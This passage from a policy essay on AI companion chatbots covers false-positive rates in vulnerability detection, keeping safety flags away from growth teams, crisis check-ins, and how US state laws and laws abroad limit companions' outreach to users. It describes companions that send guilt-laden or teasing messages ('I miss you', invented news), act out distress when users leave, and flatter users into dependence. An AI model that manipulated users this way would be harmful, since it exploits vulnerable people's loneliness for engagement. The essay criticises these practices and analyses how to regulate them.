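| Wrongly flagged | 49,925 | 47,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.6% | 48.6% |

The general formula is:

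share of flags that are right = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

where p is the prevalence. The same detector looks almost useless in one column and fairly good in the other, only because the condition is more common. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, comparing its own task to screening for a rare disease. For half the flags to be right at a prevalence of 0.15%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%.

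Clinicians might not agree on whether a flag is correct. When OpenAI asked experts to judge ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a user is at risk is a different task, but there is little reason to expect much more agreement on it.

Errors also accumulate if the detector runs every week. If each flag lasts four weeks and the weekly errors are independent, then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the users who are not at risk will be flagged at any given time. In practice the detector would wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, so the share would be lower, but some users, such as a nurse who works nights, might be flagged permanently.

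### Which responses can tolerate these errors

At the lower prevalence, the detector wrongly flags 37 people for each person it correctly flags. A response is therefore worthwhile only if it helps that one person more than it harms the other 37 combined.

Stopping outreach could plausibly pass this test. Under the contact policy described earlier, a companion may send at most two messages a week in its own voice, so a wrongly flagged user loses no more than eight messages in four weeks. She can still open the app and talk for as long as she likes. For a user in trouble, stopping outreach prevents messages that might pull her back when she is least able to resist. No study has measured that benefit, but wrongly flagged users lose little enough to justify acting without that evidence.

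Locking the account fails the test badly. Nearly 50,000 people would wrongly lose access to their companion, and some of the 1,350 correctly flagged users would lose their only confidant. Even at a prevalence of 5%, about half of the locked accounts would belong to people who were not at risk. The same objection applies to telling a relative or calling the police. An operator should take such steps only after a trained person has reviewed the case.

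Companion operators could not easily follow the British rule that a person must review every automated decision. At five minutes each, reviewing all 51,275 flags would take about 4,270 hours, or a week's work for more than 100 full-time staff. Strangers would also read the private conversations of almost 50,000 people who are fine. A better rule would require human review when a user contests a flag and before the operator does anything more than stop outreach.

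Users can contest a flag only if they know about it. The settings page could show "Messages from Theo are paused until 3 May", with a button to request a review and an explanation for anyone who asks. The notice should not come from the companion, and it should not appear on the lock screen with a remark about the user's mental health.

British operators must also evaluate whether their interventions work, and false flags make this much harder. Suppose an operator stops outreach to a random half of flagged users, and this helps only those who are at risk. With 2.6% of flags correct, the average benefit among all flagged users is about a thirty-eighth of the benefit to the people it helps. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the average benefit, the trial would need roughly 1,400 times as many people as one that enrolled only users at risk. An operator would do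 better to interview fewer flagged users first and run the trial among those who turn out to need help.

### Keeping flags away from growth teams

A list of lonely users who sleep badly and have failed to quit would help an operator protect them, but would also help a marketing team decide whom to contact. Gambling companies can already use such data for both purposes. Samsel and colleagues describe how AI can detect harmful gambling early, and warn that operators use similar analytics to make their platforms seem more rewarding, which can deepen the harm. Participants in focus groups run by Ghaharian and colleagues worried that personalisation could be used to target vulnerable people.

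The usual safeguard is to keep safety data away from the teams responsible for growth. In a companion product, a safety service could hold the flags. Before sending each message, the outreach program would check with this service, which would return only "yes" or "no". A "no" could result from quiet hours, the weekly cap, a refusal or a flag, so it would not reveal which users are vulnerable. The flags should also stay out of the companion's prompts and out of the data used to train reward models or notification algorithms. The safety service should log every attempt by staff to look up a flag.

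This separation should restrict what growth teams can see without weakening the safety team. After the MIT study, safety researchers at OpenAI suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nothing came of the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A safety team that has to persuade the product team to stop messages will sometimes fail, so it needs the power to block them itself.

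Hiding the flag from a notification algorithm is not enough if the algorithm can find the same people by other means, such as late-night chats and quick replies. The model that Williams and colleagues trained found susceptible users without a label. To check, an auditor can look at what the operator sent in April and May to users who were flagged in June. If they got more messages than similar users, or more emotional ones, the algorithm had probably learned to target them before the safety system flagged them.

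### Monitoring intimate conversations

A companion's software has to process everything a user writes in order to reply. Flagging the user as vulnerable adds a searchable conclusion about their mental health. Staff could look it up, a court could order the operator to disclose it, and a company that bought the app might acquire it along with the accounts.

An operator can reduce this risk by collecting less data. Session times and lengths are enough to detect night use and increasing hours of use, so a program can stop outreach on those grounds without analysing what anyone said. When the text matters, the safety service can store the type of flag and its date but not the sentence that triggered it, and delete the flag when it expires. The Gambling Commission similarly expects bookmakers to act on the information they have, not to screen every customer for every possible vulnerability.

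Human review is much more intrusive. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* quotes a reviewer who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living, and whose small team could not keep up with the disturbing messages. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents cannot see their teenagers' conversations by default, but in rare cases they may receive a notice if the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm.

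Users may also stop confiding in a companion if they expect it to report them. This is another reason to prefer a mild response such as stopping outreach, which discloses nothing to family, employers or the police. Some users will still object to any analysis of their mental state. An operator could let them turn off the analysis of their messages, and then use only the signs based on time and the users' attempts to leave.

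### When silence withdraws support

Some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. If an operator responded to a similar disclosure only by stopping the companion's messages, it would cut contact with a person who might have no other support.

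The gambling rules avoid this by treating marketing and help separately. A bookmaker that sees strong signs of harm must stop sending the customer offers, but it may also need to phone them. It must also have a process for escalating a risk of suicide, including to the emergency services where necessary. A companion operator could stop the companion's outreach but still send its own crisis check-in.

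If a user writes on Tuesday night that she wants to die, the companion should respond at once, in the conversation, by giving her a crisis line and encouraging her to contact someone she trusts. On Wednesday the operator could send one message asking whether she is safe and offering a way to reach a trained person. Clinicians would write this message in advance. It would be plainly worded and come from the operator, because "I've been so worried about you" from the companion might draw her further into the relationship. The notification on her lock screen should reveal nothing about the crisis.

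A false alarm does little harm, since the recipient gets one unnecessary message. The benefit is uncertain because no published trial appears to have tested such check-ins from a companion operator. Some users might find them cold or intrusive. The operator could ask people at registration whether they would want a check-in and whom else it should contact. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when they may need more support.

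Operators might also abuse an exemption for check-ins, because "Are you OK?" is an effective way to bring someone back. The rule should allow only the approved text, at most once after each crisis disclosure, with a link to help rather than to the companion. The operator should not count any resulting visit as a success. An auditor can compare the number of check-ins with the number of crisis flags, and look for a rise in flags after the operator loses its other ways of contacting absent users.

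A user who is not in crisis may still miss the messages and wonder what she did wrong. The plain notice on the settings page would help. If she asks, the companion should also be able to explain that the operator has paused its messages and that she can request a review. It should not add that it had wanted to write to her.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

The Gambling Commission defines a vulnerable customer as someone who is especially susceptible to harm "due to their personal circumstances", such as illness, debt or bereavement. These circumstances may be temporary, but they mostly exist apart from the product, whereas a user's relationship with an AI companion may itself make them vulnerable.

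Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, call these "emergent vulnerabilities". They arise through continuing interaction, so nobody can fully specify them in advance, and they fit badly into laws that protect fixed categories of people. Fortune (2025) describes a ChatGPT user named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness that a questionnaire at registration could have flagged, but who spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks. Google's Gemini helped him break free of it.

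One case can't show how often this happens. Milder changes may be common, since almost a quarter of participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern appeared more often with the relationship-seeking versions of the AI, so its design was at least partly responsible.

An operator therefore has to keep monitoring users after registration, as the British duty requires of bookmakers, and compare them with their own earlier behaviour as well as with other people. Two hours a day may be normal for someone who has always used the app that way, but worrying for someone who used it for ten minutes a day last month. The comparison also needs a fixed starting point, because a slow rise over a year will never look unusual if the program keeps updating the user's average.

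If the product is making people vulnerable, stopping outreach to them doesn't remove the cause. The operator also needs to know whether a new version of the companion produces more dependence than the old one, and the number of users flagged is a poor measure of this. In the example of a million users, suppose an update doubles the number at risk from 1,500 to 3,000. The detector would then flag 2,700 of them, along with 49,850 people who are not at risk. The total flagged would rise only 2.5%, from 51,275 to 52,550, which an operator could easily attribute to exam season or bad weather.

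The operator could detect such a change by releasing the update to a random half of its users and having clinicians interview a random sample of flagged users from each half, with their consent. If the share of correct flags rose from 2.6% to 5.1% in the half with the update, the operator should withdraw the update. Detecting that rise would take about 900 interviews in each half, by the sample-size formula used earlier for holdout tests. A large operator could fund that many, but small ones would need to pool their results or rely on a supplier that had tested the underlying model.

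## Writing the limits into law and enforcing them

An operator that profits from return visits has little reason to adopt these limits voluntarily, and American states have begun to impose some of them. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes twelve state laws on companion chatbots. All of them require operators to disclose that the user is talking to software and to refer people who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. Only some state laws affect messages to people who are away from the app, and those provisions mostly protect minors.

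### What the American statutes require

Washington has the most direct rule. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies when an operator knows that a user is under 18 or directs its product at minors. It requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against manipulative engagement techniques, and the first one listed is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". Others include telling minors that they need to return often, and simulating loneliness or guilt when they want to end a chat, spend less time on the product or delete their account.

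Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) notes that the attorney general and private individuals can enforce it through the state's Consumer Protection Act. That Act compensates individuals only for injury to their business or property. A teenager who suffered only distress would therefore probably have no claim, although her parents might have one if a message led them to pay for another month.

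The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* contains nearly the same rule on prompting minors to return and adds two useful rules, one on "variable or unpredictable rewards", which slot machines use, and one on feigned distress when a user tries to disable notifications. Operators must also offer minors or their parents tools to limit notifications. Muting an app is probably the most common way to refuse its messages, so it makes sense to keep the companion from reproaching users for it.

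Oregon's SB 1546 covers variable rewards and any attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy in response to a minor's wish to leave or cut down (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). It does not mention prompts to return, but a guilt-laden notification could break the rule on guilt if the minor had earlier said she wanted to use the app less. If she had stopped using the app without saying so, the notification would not be a response to a stated wish.

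California began with disclosure in *SB 243*, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires a reminder every three hours telling known minors to take a break. The reminder doesn't affect outreach, because it appears only while the user is already chatting.

The state's second law, SB 1119, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must turn off push notifications for them by default, and only a parent can turn them on. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, notifications stay off. The companion also may not claim to have emotions, encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggest that the child needs to return frequently.

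The notification rule became stricter during drafting. The June version banned notifications only during specified hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The final rule is easier to check because an auditor can open a child's test account and see whether anything arrives. But it also blocks useful notifications. A 15-year-old who asks her companion to remind her to use an inhaler will get no notification unless a parent steps in.

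The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. Several cover ordinary outreach by a companion: unprompted questions about the user's emotions, emotional appeals, and suggestions that the companion has feelings or a personal relationship with the user. The law also bars the companion from using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". The second condition makes the rule much stricter than a twelve-hour limit alone would be, because almost everything a companion knows about an absent user comes from an earlier session.

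Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's youth AI chatbot safety bill on 28 October. The bill's start date is 1 January 2027, and LaCasse also gives January in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. However, Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that a news report gave 1 June and that an approval memo may have changed the date.

| Law | Starts | Main rule affecting outreach to minors | Who can sue | Penalties and damages |
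|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | No prompting to return for companionship or emotional support | Attorney general and individuals | Consumer Protection Act remedies, with no fixed sum in the new law |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | No variable rewards, and no guilt when a user wants to leave or cut down | Individuals | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
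| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | No unprompted emotional questions or use of personal information from earlier sessions | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | Push notifications off unless a parent turns them on | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents | In the June draft, up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations, plus damages |
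| Georgia SB 540 | 1 July 2027 | No prompting to return, variable rewards, or distress when a user disables notifications | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per knowing violation, for each user and each day |

California may have left a gap between its two laws. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminder, and the section that does so has no delayed start. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but SB 1119's new protections start on 1 July. For the first half of 2027, operators may therefore have no duty to remind children to take breaks.

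### Which products the definitions cover

Georgia counts a system as a companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, sustains a dialogue about personal matters, and asks unprompted "emotion based questions". Oregon's definition is similar. An operator might escape both laws by instructing its model never to raise the user's feelings first. The product could still send "I miss you, come and talk" every day, because that message is not a question.

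Meta's guidelines for Project Omni already came close to this, since they required bots to avoid emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. A follow-up about a bereavement the user had mentioned would still count as unprompted if it arrived as a new message. But the law might not cover a film bot that asked only about soundtracks, however often it messaged users.

A better definition would rely on what the system can do. Washington's test is whether the system gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, and California's also includes whether it can meet a user's social needs. Gluck notes that this approach may also cover tutors and general assistants. That breadth is an advantage for a limit on outreach, because people can come to use assistants such as Dots and Muse for company.

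New York's definition is even broader. It covers any generative system with a natural-language interface and "ongoing, adaptive responses," and exempts systems for research or technical assistance only if they cannot discuss anything else.

### Whether a notification is part of an interaction

New York's law has a different weakness. A feature counts as unsafe if it does one of the twelve things "at any point during" an interaction between the user and the companion. An operator could argue that a notification on a locked phone comes before any interaction, and that no interaction takes place if the user ignores it.

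The attorney general could reply that writing to someone is itself an interaction. If the user taps the notification, the message usually becomes the first line of the chat, so it would be odd for the same message to be lawful on the lock screen and unlawful once the chat opens. The law's purpose supports that reply, but no court has decided the point, and one that reads penalties narrowly might not accept it.

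Legislators could settle it by adding "or in any message sent to the user outside a conversation". The attorney general may be able to settle it without them, because the law lets her office make rules and add to the list other features that simulate companionship.

The wording of each law matters most for borderline messages. Suppose a 16-year-old has not opened her companion app for three days, and the operator knows her age. The table gives one reading of how each statute applies to three possible notifications. For California, it assumes that a parent has turned notifications on.

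| Law | "I miss you. Come and talk." | "How did the interview go?" | "There's something I've been meaning to tell you." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Violation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Georgia | Violation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Oregon | Violation if she had said she wanted to cut down, otherwise unclear | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| New York, if a notification counts | Violation | Violation | Unclear |
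| California | Violation | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

None of the five laws clearly bans the third message, although it is the type of hook that kept people talking longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Washington and Georgia prohibit prompting a minor to return "for" companionship or emotional support, but an operator could argue that this message invites her back for news. Of the five laws, New York's is the most likely to prohibit the second message, even though it is the kindest of the three, because the companion learned about the interview in an earlier session.

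Most of these laws require only reasonable measures, so even a clear violation does not automatically make the operator liable. An operator whose filter stopped 999 reproachful messages in 1,000 might well have complied. Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules on what "reasonable" means in that state's law. According to Tobey and colleagues, the factors include how well the safeguards work and whether the operator tested, monitored and corrected them and kept records of doing so. Colorado's law also applies earlier in development than most, because it covers "optimizing" a response that simulates emotional dependence, which could include using a reward model that favours such replies.

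Connecticut instead bars operators from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. This would make it harder for an operator to defend itself by pointing to a filter, since the filter's foreseeable failures would count against the operator.

### How adults gain protection, if they do

An operator that never asks users' ages may not "know" that any of them is a minor, so Washington's rule gives operators a reason not to ask, except for products aimed at children. Oregon narrows this loophole by also covering operators that have reason to believe a user is a minor.

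New York and California close most of this gap. Under New York's law, an operator may provide the banned features only to users whose age it has checked, and it may not just take a user's word that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't require a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. In California, operators can either determine age using a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, or treat every user as a child. An operator that treated every user as a child would have to turn off push notifications for adults too, until it actually knew they were adults.

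Adults in these states have some protection from outreach while the operator does not know their age. Once the operator knows they are adults, these outreach rules do not limit how many messages it can send them. Washington still requires reminders every three hours that the companion is not human, but a person can know that and still feel guilty about ignoring the companion.

The young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed would have gained little from the rules for minors. Gambling regulators, by contrast, designed consent rules and self-exclusion for adults who may lawfully gamble. Legislators have good reasons to begin with children, since courts generally give states more room to protect them and parents lobby effectively. But keeping unsolicited messages off by default takes no freedom away from adults, who can still choose to turn them on.

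Ordinary consumer law can cover part of the gap. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. The states did not need a companion statute to sue, but they will have to persuade a court that particular conduct was deceptive or unfair. Enforcing a limit of two messages a week, by contrast, would only require counting messages.

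### The Federal Trade Commission and deceptive messages

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. An inquiry like this imposes no penalty, but the FTC can use it to obtain internal company records.

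An older FTC case is more closely related to outreach. In 2019 the agency sued the dating company Match over emails telling people without a subscription that someone had shown interest in them. According to the FTC, Match had already flagged many of the interested accounts as probably fraudulent, and recipients had to subscribe to find out who had contacted them. The FTC counted nearly 500,000 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of such an email, though some of the buyers would have subscribed anyway.

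The case is a weak precedent, though. A judge dismissed the claims about these emails in 2022 because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users write. Match settled the remaining claims, mainly about a guarantee, cancellation and billing disputes, for $14 million in August 2025.

A companion operator would have trouble using the defence that worked for Match, because no other user writes the companion's messages. If Theo tells a user that he has news for her and there is no news, the operator's own system has made the false statement. The FTC would still have to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable user about something that affected her decision. That is plausible for invented news that the user must pay to read, but much less so for "I was thinking of you" from a character the user knows is fictional.

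### China, Europe, Britain and Australia

China's measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force since July 2026, directly regulate dependence among adults as well as children. Operators must address users' dependence, remind them after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave. The exit rule is relevant to the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. Like California's break reminder, the two-hour rule does nothing for someone who isn't using the service, and an operator could comply while sending ten notifications a day. The duty to address dependence is the one that might cover outreach, if regulators treat repeated messages to a dependent user as worsening that dependence.

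The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The prohibition has applied since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The prohibition covers adults and applies whether or not the message arrives during a conversation. But the technique must distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could rarely show this for a single message such as "I miss you", and would need evidence about the whole pattern of messages and its effects.

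Data protection authorities may find their cases easier to prove. In 2025 Italy's authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million, partly because the company lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and an adequate age check. The authority did not have to show that Replika had made anyone dependent. The same approach could work against an operator that used intimate disclosures to time its notifications without a legal basis.

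Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on search services and on services where users share content with one another. A platform where users publish their own characters can fall under the Act, but a private chat with one company's companion may not. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. That would help against a companion that encourages suicide, but it would not restrict a legal message such as "You never told me how it went". Marketing and data protection law, including the consent test in RTM's case, remains more relevant to such messages.

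In Australia, industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion services to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes regulate content and do not limit how often a companion messages a child. The government has also promised a digital duty of care, which would require large platforms to prevent foreseeable harm. Depending on its scope, this duty could cover unsolicited outreach even if the law does not mention it specifically.

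### Objections to the laws

Business groups object most strongly to the breadth of New York's law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes a memo in which the Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The text partly supports this objection, because it covers a homework assistant that can also discuss a student's bad day. Such an assistant could not remember from one session to the next that a student panics before exams.

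The law allows an operator to build a version for minors without the banned features, so it is not literally a "ban", though it might become one in practice if companies found it cheaper to exclude teenagers. Supporters consider the stakes high enough to justify a strict law. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, called chatbots that drive young people to self-harm and suicide "a growing emergency" and urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged.

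Gluck, who analyses AI policy at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This is a serious question for chats. If a child writes that her dog has died, a kind reply may contain an emotional question, and the operator has to guess whether it goes "beyond a direct response". The problem is much smaller for outreach, because an unsolicited message does not respond to anything the user has just said. A rule confined to such messages could be stricter and clearer.

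Cost is a concern mainly for small companies. According to the California committee's analysis, the American Innovators Network expected SB 1119 to burden startups disproportionately, while a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements too prescriptive. TechNet, another industry group, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the final law removed much of the overlap. A company with a few hundred users will find the law's risk assessments and independent audits expensive, but it can switch notifications off at little cost.

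The industry is not united either. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119. A large company can afford audits more easily than its smaller competitors, so OpenAI's support does not refute their complaint. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

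### Free speech

Courts could strike down whole provisions under the First Amendment, which limits the power of American governments to restrict or compel speech. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, has challenged several social media laws on this ground, and the same arguments could be used against laws on AI companions.

In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) announced a suit in November against a New York law that makes platforms display warnings written by the state. NetChoice considers this compelled speech, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court blocked a similar measure in Colorado. The equivalent for companions would be notices reminding users that they are talking to AI. These are easier to defend because they state an undisputed fact, whereas whether social media harms mental health is contested.

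A second dispute is closer to the rules on engagement. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes a challenge to an Arkansas law against algorithms and design features that could cause addiction or other harms. The platforms can argue that choosing what to show people is expression. Challenges to laws that protect minors do not always succeed. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick criticised the judges on Techdirt for accepting a moral panic and ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed.

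Courts have also not settled whether a companion's messages are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a bereaved mother's case against Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that they were. An operator could argue that people design the characters, write the prompts and choose the training data, much as they would for a video game, and the Supreme Court has held that video games are protected, even for children.

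If the First Amendment protects the messages, bans on wording will be the hardest to defend because they restrict speech based on its content. New York's bans on flattery and on opinions are especially vulnerable to challenge. A state could defend a narrower ban on false statements made to sell something.

Limits on timing look safer, but courts can still block them. At the end of 2024, a federal judge in California blocked a state rule against sending minors social media notifications at night and during school hours, partly because it left other apps free to interrupt children at the same times. A quiet period that applied only to companions would face the same objection, and the state would need evidence that a companion's messages affect children differently from a sports score alert.

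The best constitutional support for outreach limits is *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company stop mailing them advertisements. The Court held that no one has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. That supports a rule that an operator must stop when the user tells it to. It supports an opt-in default less well, since someone who has never been asked is not clearly unwilling. An American legislator who expects a lawsuit should therefore put the duty to stop, the opt-in default and the wording rules in separate sections, with a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes one down.

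### Licences, lawsuits, recalls and duties of care

A law also needs someone who can find out about violations. Users see only their own notifications and may dismiss them, while the operator holds the send log, the prompts and its test results. The main enforcement routes differ in when anyone outside the company can see those records.

| Route | When outsiders can see the logs | Who pays for the investigation | What deters the operator |
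|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | At any time, as a condition of the licence | Operators, through fees | Fines and loss of permission to trade |
| Suit by an attorney general | After officials suspect a violation and demand records | Taxpayers | Penalties and court orders |
| Private suit | After a user sues, if the court orders disclosure | The user or her lawyers | Damages, legal costs and publicity |
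| Recall | Usually after reports of harm | The regulator and the operator | Withdrawal of the product or feature |
| Duty of care | In risk assessments and inspections | Operators for assessments, the regulator for checks | Fines and required changes |

Licensing gives a regulator the most leverage, as it does in gambling, but it would be hard to apply to companions. The state would have to decide which conversational products need a licence, and it could hardly license someone who runs an open model at home. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish something that generates speech would also invite the strongest First Amendment objection, because courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before speaking.

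Attorneys general avoid that problem because they act after the fact. New York's attorney general can seek an order requiring a company to return profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data. If an operator trained its notification algorithm on children's disclosures, losing the algorithm could cost it more than the fine. But an attorney general has limited staff and many other industries to watch, and needs a reason to open a case.

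Georgia's penalty deters violations only if operators expect to be caught. Suppose an operator sends unlawful messages every day for a month to 10,000 minors in the state and earns an extra $2 from each minor, or $20,000 in total. If every violation is knowing, the maximum penalty is 10,000 users × 30 days × $10,000, or $3 billion. A court would almost certainly order far less. If it ordered a thousandth of the maximum, $3 million, the messages would still be profitable on average as long as the operator's chance of having to pay was below 1 in 150. Raising the maximum would do little to deter an operator that does not expect anyone to check its logs.

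Allowing private suits means more people may look for violations. SB 243 and Oregon's law both let injured users claim $1,000 per violation without proving that they lost that much. That makes a claim over a few notifications worth bringing, especially if many users can sue together. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's bill originally allowed injured users to sue for punitive damages, but the version Hochul signed leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* found the same division in the two states' earlier laws, with private suits in California and enforcement by the attorney general in New York.

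It is difficult for one person to prove causation. A holdout test may show that a type of message makes five more people in a thousand regret returning, but it cannot show whether a particular plaintiff was one of the five. Private suits therefore work best for violations visible on a screen, such as a notification to a child whose parent never enabled notifications, and work badly against an algorithm that has learned which users respond to guilt. The threat of suits may also discourage operators from running holdout tests, because the results could be used against them in court. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the tests compulsory for large operators.

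Software can be recalled faster than cars or toys. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after completing the release. Withdrawing an entire companion, however, could cause the kind of grief that Soulmate's users described. A regulator could instead order the operator to turn off the heartbeat and the other triggers until the fault is fixed, while leaving the chat available. New York's attorney general can already ask a court for an injunction, so such an order might not need a new law there.

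A duty of care requires operators to anticipate harm and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Because the duty does not depend on a list of forbidden messages, it is harder to evade by rewording them. "The flat's quiet today" would be covered if the operator could foresee its effect. But the duty is vague, and a company can write a long risk assessment without changing its product. The duty therefore works better alongside a few exact rules, such as a message cap, than as a replacement for them.

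California has combined several of these routes. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, an operator must assess its risks to children and reduce them. An independent auditor then checks compliance and certifies the results under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general can obtain the report for cause. The reports are confidential, so parents and researchers cannot use them to compare companies.

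SB 1119 also requires operators to preserve some conversations for at least three years after a child has harmed herself or come close to it. That will help investigators after a tragedy, but this requirement is not a general duty to log notifications. A state could add an inexpensive one by requiring operators to record only each message's time, trigger and channel, and the user's contact settings when it was sent. Officials could then inspect a random sample of operators each year without waiting for a complaint. If an operator had deleted its log, the law could let the court presume that the messages broke the rules.
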